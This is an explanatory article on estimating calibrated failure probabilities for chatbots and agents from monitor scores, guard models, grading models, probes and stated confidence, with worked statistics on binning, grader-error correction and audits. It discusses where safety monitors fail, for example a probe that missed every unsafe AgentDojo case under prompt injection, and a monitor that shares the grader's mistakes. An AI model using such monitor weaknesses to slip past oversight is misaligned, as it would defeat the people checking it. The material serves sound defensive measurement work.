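# Estimating the probability of AI failures and harmful outputs from model indicators and past outcomes

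## What a calibrated failure probability is

A failure probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an AI system's output or action is to be a failure. It is calibrated if outputs or actions given that probability fail about that often. For example, if a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to each of a thousand chatbot responses, about three hundred of them should fail. The forecaster may be a person, a formula or another AI model. Meteorologists have checked probabilities of rain this way since the mid-twentieth century, and developers now apply the same check to software that monitors language models.

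Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and a second model, the monitor, gives every response a score between 0 and 1 before the user sees it. One response scores 0.9, and the operator wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. Among the stored responses, the operator finds 200 with scores close to 0.9, of which reviewers judged 60 harmful. This gives an estimated probability of 30 per cent. The score itself is only an indicator, and nothing in the way a monitor produces it guarantees that it equals the probability of harm. The share 60/200 is a conditional frequency, the frequency of failure among cases with a given indicator value. The base rate is the share of failures among all responses, whatever their score, and it is usually much lower, say 2 in 100.

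OpenAI's public moderation service also gives scores from 0 to 1. OpenAI describes each score as the model's "confidence" that a text contains a given category of harmful content, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals. In the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a user quoted an earlier version of the documentation, which stated that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

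A guard model is trained to sort text into safe and unsafe, and its score can differ from the probability that a text is unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a guard model called LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe. It subtracts the logarithm of the second estimate from the logarithm of the first to get *s*, then converts *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). By Bayes' rule, the result is correct if safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which the paper states as an assumption. A score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe". If only 2 texts in 100 are unsafe, the odds before reading the text are 2 to 98, and the same evidence raises them to 18 to 98, a probability of about 16 per cent.

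An operator who has a record of past cases can let the counts do this work, in five steps:

1. Define the failure precisely enough that two reviewers would agree on whether it happened.
2. Record the indicator's value for every case and, once it is known, the outcome: 1 for a failure, 0 otherwise.
3. Sort the cases into bins, which are ranges of indicator values such as 0.8 to 1.
4. Count the failures in each bin and divide by the number of cases in it. The result is the probability for the next case that lands there.
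5. Check these probabilities on new cases that played no part in the counting.

People are most likely to skip the last step. A table of bin frequencies exactly matches the record it was computed from, so it can only be tested on new cases.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write *Y* for the outcome and *F* for the forecast. The forecasts are calibrated if

P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that the forecaster uses. The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *Comparing Probability Forecasters*, put the same condition in terms of two functions. One, ν(*x*), gives the share of occasions on which the forecaster states *x*; the other, ρ(*x*), gives the frequency of the event on those occasions. Calibration means that ρ(*x*) = *x* wherever ν(*x*) is not zero. (A forecaster who never states 0.7 cannot be wrong about 0.7.) These frequencies can be limits in an endless sequence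 of cases, counts in a finite one, or the opinions of an observer who is comparing forecasters. A developer with a stored record has the finite counts, and has to hope that they lie close to the long-run values.

A monitor can be calibrated but lack discrimination, the ability to give failures higher probabilities than non-failures. If 2% of responses fail, a monitor that gives every response a probability of 0.02 is calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate, and an operator could not use it to choose which responses to review.

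A monitor can also rank responses perfectly and still be miscalibrated. Suppose 2% of responses are harmful, and a monitor gives 1 to every harmful response and 0 to every harmless one. Averaging its output with the constant 0.02 gives harmful responses 0.51 and harmless ones 0.01. The ranking is still perfect, but both probabilities are wrong, because every response scored 0.51 is harmful and no response scored 0.01 is. DeGroot and Fienberg use this pair of forecasters, the infallible and the constant, to show that averaging two calibrated forecasts can produce an uncalibrated one, which matters to anyone who plans to average the outputs of two monitors.

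When a forecast ranks cases well but gives the wrong numbers, relabeling fixes it easily, for example by changing 0.51 to 1 and 0.01 to 0. This works for any score whose failure frequency never falls as the score rises, a property that DeGroot and Fienberg, following Vardeman and Meeden, call semi-calibration. Relabeling can't make the constant forecast separate failures from non-failures, because it gives every case the same number. The indicator in the five steps therefore doesn't have to be a probability or look like one. It has to separate failures from non-failures to some degree, and the probabilities come from the counts.

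Many calibrated forecasters fall between the constant forecaster and the infallible one, and some are more useful than others. DeGroot and Fienberg order them by refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could add random noise to them to produce calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's. Roughly, the more refined forecaster gives more probabilities near 0 and 1 while staying calibrated. The ordering is only partial, because two calibrated monitors may each be sharper in a different range of scores, and then neither is more refined.

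Current guard models show the gap between ranking cases well and stating the right probability. Researchers often summarise calibration by the expected calibration error, the average distance between forecast and observed frequency across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each. Lek and colleagues measured errors of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, or about 9 and 14 percentage points. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only guard had an error of 4.3 per cent, and rescaling its scores with a single fitted parameter cut this to 1.5 per cent. The reasoning guard put 99.8 per cent of its scores at zero or one. When the threshold allowed only one false alarm per hundred harmless inputs, it kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content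 it catches. Replacing its scores with frequencies from past outcomes would not help much, because nearly all cases share two scores and can therefore receive little more than two probabilities, however long the record.

### One case, many classes

The 30 per cent in the opening example is the proportion of harmful responses among those with scores close to 0.9. The response on the operator's screen is either harmful or harmless, and it also belongs to other classes. It might concern medication and come at the end of a long conversation. Among earlier responses with scores near 0.9, 10 per cent of those about medication and 50 per cent of those from long conversations may have been harmful. All three frequencies can be correct, and the record does not determine which of them is the probability for this response.

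Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866, Hans Reichenbach addressed it in the twentieth century, and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises for every major interpretation of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating the probability of a single case as a degree of belief does not avoid the problem, because a believer still has to decide which objective facts should constrain the belief.

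Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the difficulty with a much-discussed example about a rodeo. Of the people who attended, 99 per cent failed to pay. The figure was 10 per cent among former Boy Scouts and a third among Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout who attended. A class limited to people exactly like him contains only Alfred, so it provides no frequency for estimating the probability that he failed to pay. Choosing how narrow to make a bin involves the same trade-off, because a narrower bin holds cases more like the new one but fewer of them.

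Roth and Tolbert's main argument is more encouraging: the problem shrinks when a model makes a great many predictions. Suppose two models both match the failure rates of every class anyone has checked, but their forecasts differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of cases. These disputed cases fall into two groups, those where the first model's forecast is higher and those where it is lower. In the larger group, the two average forecasts are more than ε apart, so the observed failure rate cannot be within ε/2 of both. At least one model is therefore wrong there, and the data show which one and in which direction to correct it. Each correction lowers that model's mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, after on the order of 1/ε³ rounds. For two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that agreement to within 5 percentage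 points on 95 per cent of cases would take roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 data points.

An AI developer can easily collect 34,000 responses, but may not easily get a trustworthy verdict on each. Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that the models end up agreeing on nearly all cases without anyone learning the true probability for any single case. This is acceptable for most of an operator's purposes, because a rule such as "send responses with scores near 0.9 to a reviewer" applies to the whole class of such responses, and its value depends on the failure rate of that class.

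### From rain forecasts to language models

The practice of scoring probabilities goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), an article by Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. Brier was worried about forecasters shaping their forecasts to suit the grading system, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed a score based on the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which forecasters could not improve by stating anything other than their honest estimates. He tried it on ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Forecasting a 30 per cent chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the real forecasts contained information beyond the base rate.

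Brier also sorted 85 forecasts into ranges, compared each range with the observed frequency of rain, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. This covers most of the five-step procedure. Anticipating the notion of refinement, he cautioned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because the most useful ones generally fall in the extreme ranges.

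Machine learning researchers later adopted both the score and the comparison by bins. In AI safety, they apply both to forecasts about quite different things, and it matters which of these a given probability refers to.

The smallest is a single response. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a response will end up unsafe when the model has produced only its first few tokens (words or pieces of words). For training targets, Huang and colleagues let the model continue 16 times from the same point, have a judge model label each continuation, and take the share labelled unsafe. On one set of prompts, ProbGuard's mean squared error against these shares was 0.0141, compared with 0.1151 for the best competing method. These figures are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores, which are measured against recorded outcomes of 0 or 1. Where the true risk is one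 half, a perfect forecaster would score 0 against the judged shares but 0.25 against recorded outcomes. Several of the competitors were also guards designed to classify finished text rather than predict how a response will continue.

A forecast can also cover an agent's whole task, in which a model takes many actions in a row, such as editing files or sending messages, and one harmful action makes the task a failure. The probability for a single action does not apply to the whole task. If each of 200 actions independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing harm, the task would fail about 18 per cent of the time. Real actions are hardly independent, since an agent that has misread its instructions may go wrong at every step, so forecasts about tasks need a record of task outcomes.

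The largest unit is the release of a new model, where the developer wants to know how often a given kind of misbehaviour will occur across all its use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares predicted with actual rates for 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and release in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and finds a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation mainly measures discrimination, because forecasts that were all exactly three times the actual rate would still correlate perfectly on that scale.

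The procedure is open to two doubts at every level. The first is whether past frequencies attached to a monitor's score deserve the same trust as those behind a rain forecast. A rain forecast starts from physical causes of rain such as pressure, humidity and wind, whereas a monitor's score is one trained model's assessment of another's output. The second is whether the record still applies, since it comes from last month's users and last month's model. A new kind of attack or a new model version can change how often failures occur, or how often a score of 0.9 accompanies a failure. The monitor can change too. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores, so policies that rely on those scores "may need recalibration over time".

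## Defining the failure, labelling past cases and choosing an indicator

Each entry in the record pairs an indicator value with an outcome. Before creating the entries, someone must decide what counts as a failure, which unit to count failures over and who judges them. Mistakes in these decisions affect every probability estimate, because the later steps only count what the record contains.

### A definition that two graders would apply alike

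"Harmful" is too vague to count. One reviewer may object to any response that names a poison, and another only to a response that explains how to make one. A usable definition says what the response must contain, what evidence settles the matter and how to treat borderline cases. For the company's chatbot it might read:

> The response gives instructions, quantities or sources that a reader could use to injure someone, and the user's message did not already contain them. A refusal followed by general remarks about the danger does not count. The reviewer judges the text alone.

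The harm an agent does may come to light only after it has stopped working, so its definition also needs a time horizon:

> Between receiving the task and 24 hours after reporting it finished, the agent deletes a file, or sends one outside the company, without an instruction that covers that file. Whether this happened is decided from the file server's log.

A failure probability is well defined only for a fixed time window, because a longer window can only add failures. The window also determines when an outcome becomes final. If an operator records this morning's tasks as 0 (no failure) because nothing has happened yet, the most recent tasks will look safer than they are.

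To test a definition, two graders label the same cases separately and compare their labels. Raw agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. Suppose each grader marks 2 per cent of responses as failures and the two agree on 98 per cent of responses. Each grader has then marked only half of the responses that the other marked as failures. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Chance agreement here is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.961)/(1 − 0.961), or about 0.49.

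Labels are more reliable when graders answer narrow questions. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) splits the judgement in two: whether the response refuses, and whether it provides "operationally useful harmful content". A human annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing the grading model's labels, and the two agreed on the harmful-content question with a kappa of 0.86. A simple search for telltale phrases labelled under 1 per cent of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Agreement tends to fall when graders must choose between more categories. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, two grading models labelled the same 15,822 responses and reached a kappa of 0.787 on safe against unsafe but 0.626 on four categories.

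Agreement also depends on the topic. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), grading models recognise explicit harms such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice. A single kappa for the whole record can therefore hide a topic where the labels are close to arbitrary, so an operator should compute kappa separately for each topic.

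### How the unit changes the number

Suppose a monitor checks each step of an agent's task and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless steps. One alarm is enough to stop the task and call a person, so the burden on the operator depends on how many harmless tasks have at least one false alarm. If a harmless task has ten steps and the alarms are independent, the chance of no alarm is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, so the monitor interrupts 40.1 per cent of such tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives 22.6 per cent for five steps and 64.2 per cent for twenty.

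Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose the monitor raises 500 false alarms over 1,000 harmless tasks of ten steps each, a rate of 5 per cent per step. If some feature of a task, such as medical vocabulary, sets off the monitor at every step, the alarms fall in only 50 tasks, or 5 per cent. If no task has more than one alarm, they fall in 500 tasks, or 50 per cent. In general, when each of *n* steps has false-alarm rate *p*, the rate per task lies between *p* and the smaller of *np* and 1. Collecting more steps does not narrow this range unless we also record which steps belong to the same task.

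The same arithmetic applies to failures, as in the earlier example of 200 actions with a 0.1 per cent risk each. An operator who wants probabilities for tasks should therefore keep one entry per task, with one indicator value (such as the highest score of any step) and one outcome.

Gao tested how much it matters whether the unit is a single attempt or a case containing several attempts. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions the user never gave in a tool's output. An agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B made ten attempts at each case, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, scored each attempt. For single attempts the probe had an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Gao then set a threshold meant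 to let safe attempts trigger alarms in at most 5 per cent of cases. At that threshold the probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao calls the evidence insufficient because the study had required at least 40 such cases in advance, and ten attempts per case is a stress test rather than normal use. Even so, the difference between the two results is a good reason to choose the unit before looking at any measure of an indicator's quality.

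### When a model does the labelling

Reading thousands of responses is slow, so most labels come from a grading model, a language model that receives the definition of failure and checks whether each response meets it. Two numbers describe its mistakes: sensitivity, the share of real failures it labels as failures, and specificity, the share of harmless cases it labels as harmless.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of responses are failures, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. Among 10,000 responses there are 10 failures, and the grader finds 8. It also mislabels about 100 of the 9,990 harmless responses (1 per cent) as failures. The record then contains about 108 failures, a rate of 1.08 per cent, which is nearly eleven times the true rate.

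Write *r* for the true failure rate, *r\** for the apparent rate, α for sensitivity and β for specificity. Then

*r\** = α*r* + (1 − β)(1 − *r*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the apparent rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − β)/(2 − α − β), and too low when it is above. For the grader in the example, this threshold is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8 per cent. Most serious failures are rarer than that in ordinary use, so their apparent rate is too high. In an adversarial test where half of all attacks succeed, the apparent rate would be only 40.5 per cent.

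A real grader can be much less specific. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares a grading model with human labels on 500 responses. The grader missed only 3 of the 186 responses that people judged unsafe, but it flagged 43 of the 314 that people judged safe, a specificity of 86 per cent. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless context, which is why the chatbot definition above covers such responses. People judged 37 per cent of the sample unsafe, while the grader flagged 45 per cent. With the same error rates and a true failure rate of 2 per cent, the grader would flag about 15 per cent.

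Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for disease screening. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

*r* = (*r\** + β − 1)/(α + β − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079/0.79, which is the true failure rate of 0.1 per cent. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the grader would produce if nothing had failed, and the denominator corrects for the failures the grader misses.

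The correction becomes unreliable when its denominator, Youden's *J*, is close to zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a grader with *J* = 0 flags failures and harmless cases at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about how many failures there are. When *J* is small but not zero, the correction magnifies every error in its inputs.

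The correction can also return impossible values, and often does when failures are rare. The grader in the example flags about 108 of every 10,000 responses on average, but about one time in five it will flag fewer than 100 by chance, which makes the corrected failure rate negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, name this as one of the method's two main weaknesses. The other is that the original formula treats the test's accuracy as known, when in practice it is an estimate.

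That second weakness is severe for rare failures. If an operator estimates the specificity as 99 per cent from 1,000 hand-labelled harmless responses, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, three times the failure rate. The same problem arises in a survey of pregnant women described by Edwards and colleagues, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3 per cent. The correction reduces this to 2.4 per cent, but the standard error is 3.7 points, largely because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and a rule for dividing the hand-labelling between failures and non-failures. When failures are rare, nearly all the uncertainty from the grader's error rates comes from the specificity, so most of the labels should go to harmless cases.

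Finally, the correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for all the answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used grading models to mark two small models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one grader had a *J* of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying error rates estimated on one model's answers to both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures a grader's error rates on 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments, applies them to 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

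The assumption is especially doubtful when the operator applies the correction bin by bin. A grader probably mislabels harmless responses more often when they look dangerous, and a monitor gives high scores to the same responses. Correcting every bin with the average specificity would then overestimate failures in the top bins and underestimate them in the bottom ones. Where the error rates vary with the score, the operator has to estimate them separately for different score ranges.

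Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the failure rate in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the grader's verdicts on that sample differ from its verdicts on the whole record. In Fiedler's simulations, a version of this method performed better than the Rogan-Gladen correction as graders became less accurate. However, Lee and colleagues show that it can become biased when the hand-labelled cases come from a different population, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid as long as the grader's errors depend only on the true label. When failures are very rare, it may be simpler to have people read every flagged case. In the example, they would read 108 responses and miss only the two failures the grader did not flag.

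### Outcomes that nobody sees

Once a company blocks responses with high scores, it stops learning what those responses would have done. A reviewer can still read a blocked response, which is a good reason to define the failure by the text wherever possible. The problem is worse for agents, because when a monitor stops an agent partway through a task, nobody sees what it would have done next. Recording the stopped task as a failure assumes that the monitor was right, while recording it as harmless makes the highest score bin look safe. The operator can instead let a random share of stopped tasks run to the end in an isolated copy of the system, where they can do no damage, and record what happens.

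Selective review causes a similar gap at the other end of the scale. Suppose a monitor flags 400 of 10,000 responses, and reviewers read only those and find 120 failures. The failure rate of 30 per cent is correct for the flagged responses, but the outcomes of the other 9,600 are unknown. If the operator records them all as harmless, the low-score bins show a failure rate of zero, and the overall base rate is calculated as 1.2 per cent.

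An audit of the unflagged responses can correct this. The reviewers also read 960 of the 9,600 unflagged responses, chosen at random, and find 8 failures. Each unflagged response had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each failure found represents 10. That gives an estimate of 80 failures among the unflagged responses, a rate of 0.8 per cent, and raises the estimated base rate to 200 in 10,000, or 2 per cent. The monitor therefore missed an estimated 40 per cent of all failures, which the reviewers could not have calculated from the flagged cases alone.

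The chance of selection need not be the same for every response. An operator may audit one in five of the scores just below the threshold and one in a hundred of the lowest. If πᵢ is the probability with which response *i* entered the audit and *y*ᵢ is its outcome, the failure rate in a bin is

Σ(*y*ᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ),

with both sums over the reviewed responses in that bin. The operator has to fix these probabilities in advance, store them with the record and give every response some chance of selection. Cases that reviewers pick because they look interesting, or that users report, have no known probability and cannot go into the formula.

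Medical researchers lack that control when outcomes are missing. In the HIV survey, 19 of 244 participants refused the test. Edwards and colleagues had to estimate each person's probability of taking part from age, education and two other characteristics, and assume that nothing else mattered. Weighting changed their corrected estimate only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent. An auditor who draws the sample knows the probabilities, so does not have to make that assumption.

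Audits of rare failures remain imprecise. Finding 8 missed failures in the audit is compatible with a true total of about 35 to 160. Reviewers who use a grading model for the audit face the specificity problem again, because even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would add about 10 false failures to the 8 real ones.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. An indicator based on these probabilities might be the average probability of the tokens it picked, the average over the least probable tenth of those tokens, or the entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives. These indicators require almost no extra computation for anyone who runs the model, but companies that sell access often do not reveal the probabilities.

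These numbers measure how predictable the text was, and a wrong answer can be as predictable as a right one. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested this on programs, which they could run against a set of tests to see whether they worked. For each program from four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they computed 17 scores based on token probabilities, agreement among sampled programs or another model's verdict. On two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the best score for each combination of model and task set had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and no score was best for every combination. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks, the relation was reversed for two of the models. CodeLlama's failing programs had an average token probability of 0.956, compared with 0.943 for its working ones.

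### Stated confidence

The simplest indicator is the model's own stated confidence. The user asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and subtracts that number from 100 to get the model's stated probability of failure as a percentage. This works with any model, including those whose internals the provider keeps secret.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A human volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each. A refusal or an unreadable reply counted as a random answer with 25 per cent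 confidence, so that models could not improve their scores by declining hard questions.

The benchmark's main measure is the Brier score, here the mean squared difference between stated confidence and correctness (1 or 0). Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. That score is easy to beat for a model that is usually right, because it could do so by always stating its overall accuracy. The last column of the table gives the score each model would get that way, calculated from the published accuracies.

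| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

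By this standard, the volunteer's confidence was the most informative in the table, with half the error of a constant forecast. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence, taken as stated, was no better than a constant forecast, and Flash-Lite's was worse. Good stated confidence is thus possible, but an operator cannot assume it from a model's accuracy or release date, since Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in the test. The benchmark used 200 English multiple-choice questions and a single volunteer, so small differences mean little. It also did not test whether a model can state how likely its response is to be harmful, rather than incorrect.

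### Agreement among repeated samples

A third kind of indicator comes from asking the model the same question many times. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same, and computes the share of answers in each group. If 50 answers fall into groups of 35, 10 and 5, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The largest share, 0.7, can serve as a confidence score. Semantic entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, summarises all the shares. It is 0.80 here and would be 0 if every answer had the same meaning.

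In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied when the share of a model's sampled answers that give the most common answer is a calibrated probability that this answer is right. They ran over 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, drawing 50 answers per question from models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small base models were as well calibrated as large ones.

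Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models learn. Suppose a model's largest share is 0.7 on a class of questions, but the answer in that group is right only 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the probability of those answers would reduce the model's prediction error, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will divide among the groups. They tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict that division directly from the question. Models for which the add-on succeeded were also better calibrated.

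The explanation gives no reason to expect calibration in the models most people use. Developers turn base models into assistants with further training that rewards preferred answers, and many of the resulting models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example conversations were better calibrated than a version then trained on preferences between answers. Calibration in mathematics was also poor when models reasoned step by step before answering. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, although its share was well below 1. The share is still a candidate indicator for such models, but converting it into a probability requires a record of outcomes.

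Agreement among responses cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. If a model gives the same false answer 50 times, its semantic entropy is zero. The method is better suited to failures that are visible in the response. If the program sorts responses into harmful and harmless, the harmful share estimates the chance that the next response to that prompt will be harmful, apart from sorting errors. The training targets for ProbGuard, described earlier, are shares of this kind. The drawback is that judging one response requires generating dozens.

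### Probes on internal activations

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A probe takes these activations as input and learns from past outcomes to predict failure. Because a response has many tokens, the probe first has to combine their activations, for example by taking a plain average, taking a weighted average with learned weights, or measuring how pairs of features vary together across the text (a covariance probe).

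*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with the stated confidence of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that answers questions about future news events. The model reads news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability. The researchers trained probes on all 36 layers to predict whether the answer would turn out right, and chose a covariance probe at layer 21. On 3,020 test answers, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The model was right 70 per cent of the time when it stated 93 per cent, and 44 per cent of the time when it stated 75 per cent.

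The two indicators ranked right and wrong answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, so the probe's advantage was only in calibration. The comparison favoured the probe, which had learned from recorded outcomes, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. An operator with the same record could correct the stated confidence too, for example by counting how often answers stated at 93 per cent were right. Sarfati and colleagues included corrected stated confidence in a separate test on mathematics, using a model trained to state its confidence well. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143, but the probe ranked answers better than the best alternative, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865.

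Results from two general-purpose models are stronger evidence that a probe can add information. For GLM-4.5-Air, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and it still did better on cases where the reasoning had not already revealed the answer's probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference in AUROC could have been due to chance.

Probes can also give an early warning. In the news-forecasting model, probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. But probes have no access to hidden facts. Gao points out that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so an ideal reader of the whole text could predict at least as well. In practice, a probe can extract, with little compute, information that a real reader of the text would miss.

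### Scores from a separate monitor

The guard models described in the previous section are separate monitors. A general language model can also serve as a monitor if instructed to rate a response or an agent's actions. A monitor needs no access to the internals of the model it checks. An operator can keep the same monitor when that model changes, but may need a new record of how the monitor's scores relate to failures.

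Reading a response does not always show whether it failed. When Rathnasuriya and Yang asked a language model to judge programs without running them, its scores had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63. A monitor trained on the behaviour of the model it monitors may do better. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) train a forecaster that reads a reasoning trace from another model and predicts what that model will do on new inputs, without first trying to explain how the model works.

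The monitor should not make the same errors as the grader that labels the outcomes. If one model does both jobs, the record mostly measures that model's consistency. When the model mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one, it will give the response a high score and then label it a failure, so the high-score bins will overstate the failure rate. The hand-labelled audit guards against this because people are less likely to make the same mistakes as the model.

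### What recalibration cannot add

Any of these indicators can produce badly scaled numbers, and a record of outcomes can correct the scale. To measure how much this helps, Rathnasuriya and Yang converted their token-based scores into probabilities with two standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from score to probability, and isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never changes direction. The researchers fitted each method on four fifths of the programs and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served once as the test set.

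Platt scaling greatly improved the Brier scores, but the scaled probabilities were little better than a constant forecast. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, the average token probability, taken as the probability that the program works, had a Brier score of 0.856 before scaling and 0.061 after. Only 6.5 per cent of CodeLlama's programs worked, and forecasting 6.5 per cent every time also scores 0.061. The Brier skill score, which measures improvement over such a constant forecast on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.001. Across the four models, the highest skill score on BigCodeBench was about 0.01 to 0.02. On the easier MBPP+ tasks, one model reached 0.041, but most values were far lower.

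Recalibration is a form of the relabelling described earlier, so it cannot separate programs that share a score. If the proportion of working to failing programs is nearly the same at every score, the accurate probability at every score is close to the base rate, whatever recalibration curve is fitted.

An indicator can still be useful when its skill score is near zero. The quarter of CodeLlama's programs with the highest average token probability all failed the BigCodeBench tests, so an operator who knew this could discard them without losing any working programs. Yet forecasting a 0 per cent chance of passing for that quarter and 8.7 per cent for the rest would give a skill score of only about 0.02, because when successes are this rare, even a real difference in rates hardly changes the average squared error. The pattern is the opposite of what one would expect from a measure of confidence,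 so it would have to hold on new programs before an operator relied on it.

These results come from small open models writing short Python programs, and Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether the results extend to larger models. Where they do hold, the next step is to find a better indicator rather than fit a better curve. In an exploratory analysis of two of the models, activations in many of the middle and later layers were spread over more directions for failing programs than for working ones. This suggests that a probe might find a difference that token probabilities do not show, but the researchers did not build one to test this.

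## Turning past outcomes into probabilities by binning

Suppose the operator of the company's chatbot has a record of 10,000 responses, each with the monitor's score and a label, harmful or harmless. The numbers are invented, and the labels contain no errors. In all, 400 responses were harmful, so the base rate is 4 per cent. Counting failures in five score ranges gives this table:

| Monitor's score | Responses | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
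|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | 0.35–0.71% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 4.7–7.6% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 700 | 105 | 15% | 12.5–17.8% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 300 | 165 | 55% | 49–61% |

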